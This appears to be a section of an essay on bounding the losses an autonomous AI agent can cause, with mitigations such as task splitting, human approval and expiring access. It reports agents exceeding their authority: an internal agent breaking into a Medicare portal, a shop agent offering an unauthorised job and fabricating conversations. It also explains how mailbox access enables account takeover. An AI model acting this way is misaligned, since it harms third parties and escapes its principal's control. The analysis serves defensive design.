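The most common debt so far has been cloud computing billed after use, but on an open-ended task the agent can also take on kinds of debt that nobody thought to block. Such debts can push the principal's total loss past its bound even when the agent stays within its spending bound.

Trading with borrowed money, or leverage, is one way to do it. In an example that Nof1 published from the first Alpha Arena contest, Claude's account was worth $12,296 and held bitcoin contracts worth $68,732. Let C be the value of the account, N the size of the position and d the fraction by which the price falls. Leaving the account's other positions aside, the shortfall is

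dN − C, or zero if that is negative.

With these figures, a fall of 18% would use up the whole account, and a fall of 25% would leave a shortfall of $4,887. The exchange would normally close the position much earlier, in this case after a fall of about 6%. But prices can jump past the closing level in a fast market, and the exchange's terms then determine whether the trader owes any shortfall.

Anthropic's shop nearly took on a liability without making any payment. In the second version of the shop, an employee asked to lock in the price of a large quantity of onions for January. The shop agent's supervisor, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would pay the difference if the market price was higher, and the customer would pay it if the market price was lower.

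Nobody had to pay anything on signing, so a spending cap wouldn't have stopped the deal. At a market price of $1.65 a pound the shop would have owed $400, and the draft set no maximum. The agents dropped the plan only after another employee told them that an American law of 1958 bans onion futures. A clause capping the price at $1 a pound would have limited the debt to $140, which a budget check could have reserved. (It would still have been illegal.)

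The shop agent also began negotiating with an employee to act as its security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and Anthropic notes that the rate was well below California's minimum wage. The total owed in wages grows until someone ends the job. Whether such an offer binds the principal is a legal question, but software that checks only payments won't detect the offer before wages are due.

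### Harms without an agreed price

Some damage never results in a charge. The firm's agent might send the customer list to a possible partner, delete the only copy of the labelled pictures while tidying up, or email so many strangers that mail providers start treating the firm's address as spam. These harms break only the total-loss bound, and nobody can say by how much.

Hua and colleagues list privacy harm, defamation and psychological harm among the failures with no agreed measure in money, and call for measurable stand-ins that a contract could use. Deleted files are a little easier to value, since replacing them has a cost. The pictures would cost about $300 to replace, unless the seller has disappeared or the firm had corrected the labels by hand.

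Damage to a principal's reputation is harder to limit. When an employee reported thefts from Anthropic's shop, the agent proposed to message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way to find out who they were. In an ordinary shop, a plan like that could lead the agent to accuse innocent customers.

Even if a firm can't put a price on such a harm, it can often limit the harm in its own unit. It can let the agent read at most 20 customer records, allow ten messages a day to strangers, and make an hourly backup that the agent can't delete. The stake is then $500, 20 records, ten messages a day and one hour's work. The firm still has to decide whether it accepts losing all of this, and the answer depends on what the records contain, since one medical file can matter more than 20 delivery addresses.

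These limits make the agent less useful for this job. With only 20 records, it can't work out which of 2,000 existing customers are most likely to buy the classifier, and at ten messages a day it needs 20 working days to reach 200 prospects.

### Accounts that the payment limit doesn't cover

When the isolation that Proof-Carrying Contracts require breaks, connected accounts are usually the cause. An agent can bypass the wallet by buying through a browser that has saved the firm's card details, or through a shopping account that the firm linked months ago.

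Email needs particular care because it can give an agent access to other accounts. Most online services will email a password-reset link to the registered address when anyone requests one, so an agent that can read the company mailbox can take over any account that relies on that mailbox alone for resets. Suppose one of them is an advertising account with a stored card and a monthly limit of $10,000. An agent with a $500 monthly limit could then spend up to $10,500 in a month.

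Here even the spending bound fails, and so does the total-loss bound. The mailbox also lets the agent accept contracts, apologise on the firm's behalf and forward confidential files. To know what is at risk, the firm would need a list of every account the agent can reach, then every account that can be reached through those, and so on, and few firms have one.

### The Medicare breach

An agent can also cause harm through a website where its principal has no account. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, *Information Age*, reconstructs one case from emails and text messages laid before the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian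 Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

The agent found a way to make the portal's server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

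In *Press conference* (2026), held on 24 September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that the agent had accessed public and non-public files. He said that nobody believed at that stage that it had accessed personal information, but that investigations were continuing.

The task involved no purchase, so a spending cap of zero would have changed nothing. Escrow, insurance of the sum entrusted and offer safety would not have helped either. OpenAI, the principal here, was harmed in other ways. Information Age reports that the incident led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

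Part of the harm also fell on Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, which had to investigate and repair a system it had never offered to the agent. The loss L includes such harm only if it leads to claims, penalties or lost trust for the principal. Even a perfect bound on OpenAI's total loss would therefore not have protected the agency.

No one noticed quickly, either. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, following a review of billions of test and training runs. The company wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, and the message went unread for a day and a half.

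### Splitting the task into steps

One response is to split an open-ended task into a series of closed ones. The firm could first have the agent list 20 possible customers, using stored copies of web pages and no money. After a person approved the list, the agent could write to those 20 people from a new mailbox, and in a third step it could spend $150 on prepaid advertisements. Each step has its own list of permitted actions and its own stake, and the stakes must total no more than $500.

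Limiting the agent to stored pages would have prevented the Medicare breach, because the agent could not have sent anything to the live server. But an agent limited this way also cannot use any site that has to be queried live, including the useful parts of a statistics portal.

Anthropic's shop offers some evidence that fixed steps help with ordinary mistakes too. One of the most effective changes in the second version was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request. Customers then faced higher prices and longer waits, but the estimates were more realistic.

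Splitting a task into steps doesn't remove the open-endedness entirely. The firm may not know how many steps it will need, so it has to set the total budget first and stop when it runs out. Steps that are harmless separately can also do damage together. If the agent reads customer records in one step and writes to strangers in another, it can leak the records. The second step should start with only the approved list, without the agent's memory of the first.

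The main drawback is that the agent can no longer follow up an unexpected opportunity. If a prospect replies that a rival firm is for sale, or that a free stand has come up at a trade fair tomorrow, the agent has to stop and wait for someone to define a new step.

### Letting the agent prepare and a person commit

The firm can also let the agent search, compare and draft freely, as long as a person takes every action that binds the firm. Bansal and colleagues see benefits in agents that assist human decisions instead of replacing them, particularly when the stakes are high.

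The approval has to cover promises as well as payments. Anthropic's shop agent had no payment interface, so a human checked each purchase. The agent could still hand out discounts, discuss onion contracts and offer someone a job, because it could write to customers freely. The firm's agent can therefore draft messages to strangers but not send them.

A second AI agent is a poor substitute for the person. Seymour Cash, the supervising agent, had to approve the shop's financial decisions. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that the supervisor and the shop agent ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Arithmetic is also best left to ordinary code. In one message, the supervisor reported revenue of $2,649.20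 against a target of $15,000 and put the gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

Nobody should be able to become the approver by persuading the agent. During a vote on the supervisor's name, an employee convinced the shop agent, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for one option. The agent ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir was the new chief executive, and the project's overseers had to reverse it. A real business should record who the approver is in software that the agent can't change.

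Reviewing every transaction can take a lot of human time. Qwen made 1,418 trades in two weeks, and spending two minutes on each would take 47 hours. People who approve hundreds of similar requests will probably also stop reading them. Wagman argues that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout. That, along with some research, may be enough for a firm that makes three purchases a week.

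For a final human signature to protect the principal, the agent's preparation must also be harmless. The OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal while gathering information, so a signature at the end would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

### Reversible actions and waiting periods

Some actions are easy to undo if the firm prepares beforehand. Deleted files can go to a folder that the agent can't empty, messages can go out after an hour's delay, and bookings can be refundable. As long as the firm can still undo an action by itself, it can lose only the time and money needed to undo it.

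Flexibility usually costs extra. Suppose a stand at a trade fair costs $200, or $240 if it can be refunded until a week before the fair. On average, the refundable stand is cheaper only if the chance of cancelling by then is more than one in six.

A waiting period protects the firm only if someone checks the agent's actions during it. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to record what its agent had done, so a 14-day cooling-off period would have ended nearly six weeks earlier. The waiting period should therefore match how often a person checks. Some jobs allow no useful delay. For example, a trading agent that makes decisions every three minutes can't hold its orders until the next morning.

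Disclosure is the important exception. The firm can hold a message for an hour before sending it, but once the message is sent, a right to cancel cannot undo the disclosure.

### Access that ends with the step

The firm can give the agent a new mailbox that no other account uses for password resets, rather than connecting the company mailbox for the whole project. It can grant access to one folder for one afternoon, and open the browser without stored cards or logins. These permissions end when the step ends, so a prompt injection a month later cannot use them.

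Anthropic did something similar in the first version of its shop. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler. This helped when the agent invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, threatened to look for another restocking service, and claimed to be a person in a blue blazer. With a real mailbox, it could have sent that threat to a real supplier.

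These limits mainly make the agent less convenient to use. Someone has to grant each permission, and the agent can't answer a customer who writes at night after its access has expired. Without access to old correspondence, it also lacks much of the context that makes an assistant helpful. Limiting access to the firm's own accounts also doesn't restrict what the agent does on public websites. The agent in the Medicare case needed no account there, so only limits on its outgoing traffic could have stopped it.

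### Computing time bought in advance

The computing purchase from the original $500 task shows what a repair looks like in full. The machines cost $12 an hour, and the firm expects the training job to take about eight hours. Instead of opening an account that bills at the end of the month, a person buys ten hours for $120. The agent receives a credential that can use those hours and do nothing else. In the table, the agent pays for the computing in two different ways:

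| What happens | Cost if the provider bills afterwards | Cost with ten prepaid hours |
|---|---|---|
| The job takes 8 hours | $96 | $120, with 2 hours left over |
| The job takes 12 hours | $144 | $120 for an unfinished job, or $144 if a person adds 2 hours |
| The agent leaves the machines running for a week | $2,016 | $120 |
| The agent rents 20 times as many machines for a week | $40,320 | $120, used up in half an hour |

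A possible debt has become an ordinary purchase. The worst outcome is now a waste of $120 inside the stake.

This works only if the provider can't charge the firm more than the balance. The account must have no stored card and no automatic top-up. The provider's terms must also rule out later charges for storage or data transfer, which often continue after the machines stop. If the provider goes out of business, the firm loses any unused time, which is again worth at most $120.

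This protection has several drawbacks for the firm. It wastes $24 if the job goes as expected and the provider doesn't refund unused hours. If the job runs long, it stops at ten hours, possibly in the middle of the night, and waits for a person. Everything computed so far could also be lost, so the training program should save its progress outside the provider's account every half hour. At most $6 of work would then need repeating. The agent also can't rent more machines to speed up the job, even when that would be sensible, without using up its hours faster.

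Prepaying for machine time also doesn't limit what the agent does with the machines. It could use them to attack someone else's website, and the firm might face claims far above $120. To prevent that, the provider or the firm's software has to block all network traffic except to the dataset and the place where the results go. That restriction works for the training job, whose inputs are known before it starts, but not for the customer search, which mostly involves contacting people the firm has never heard of.
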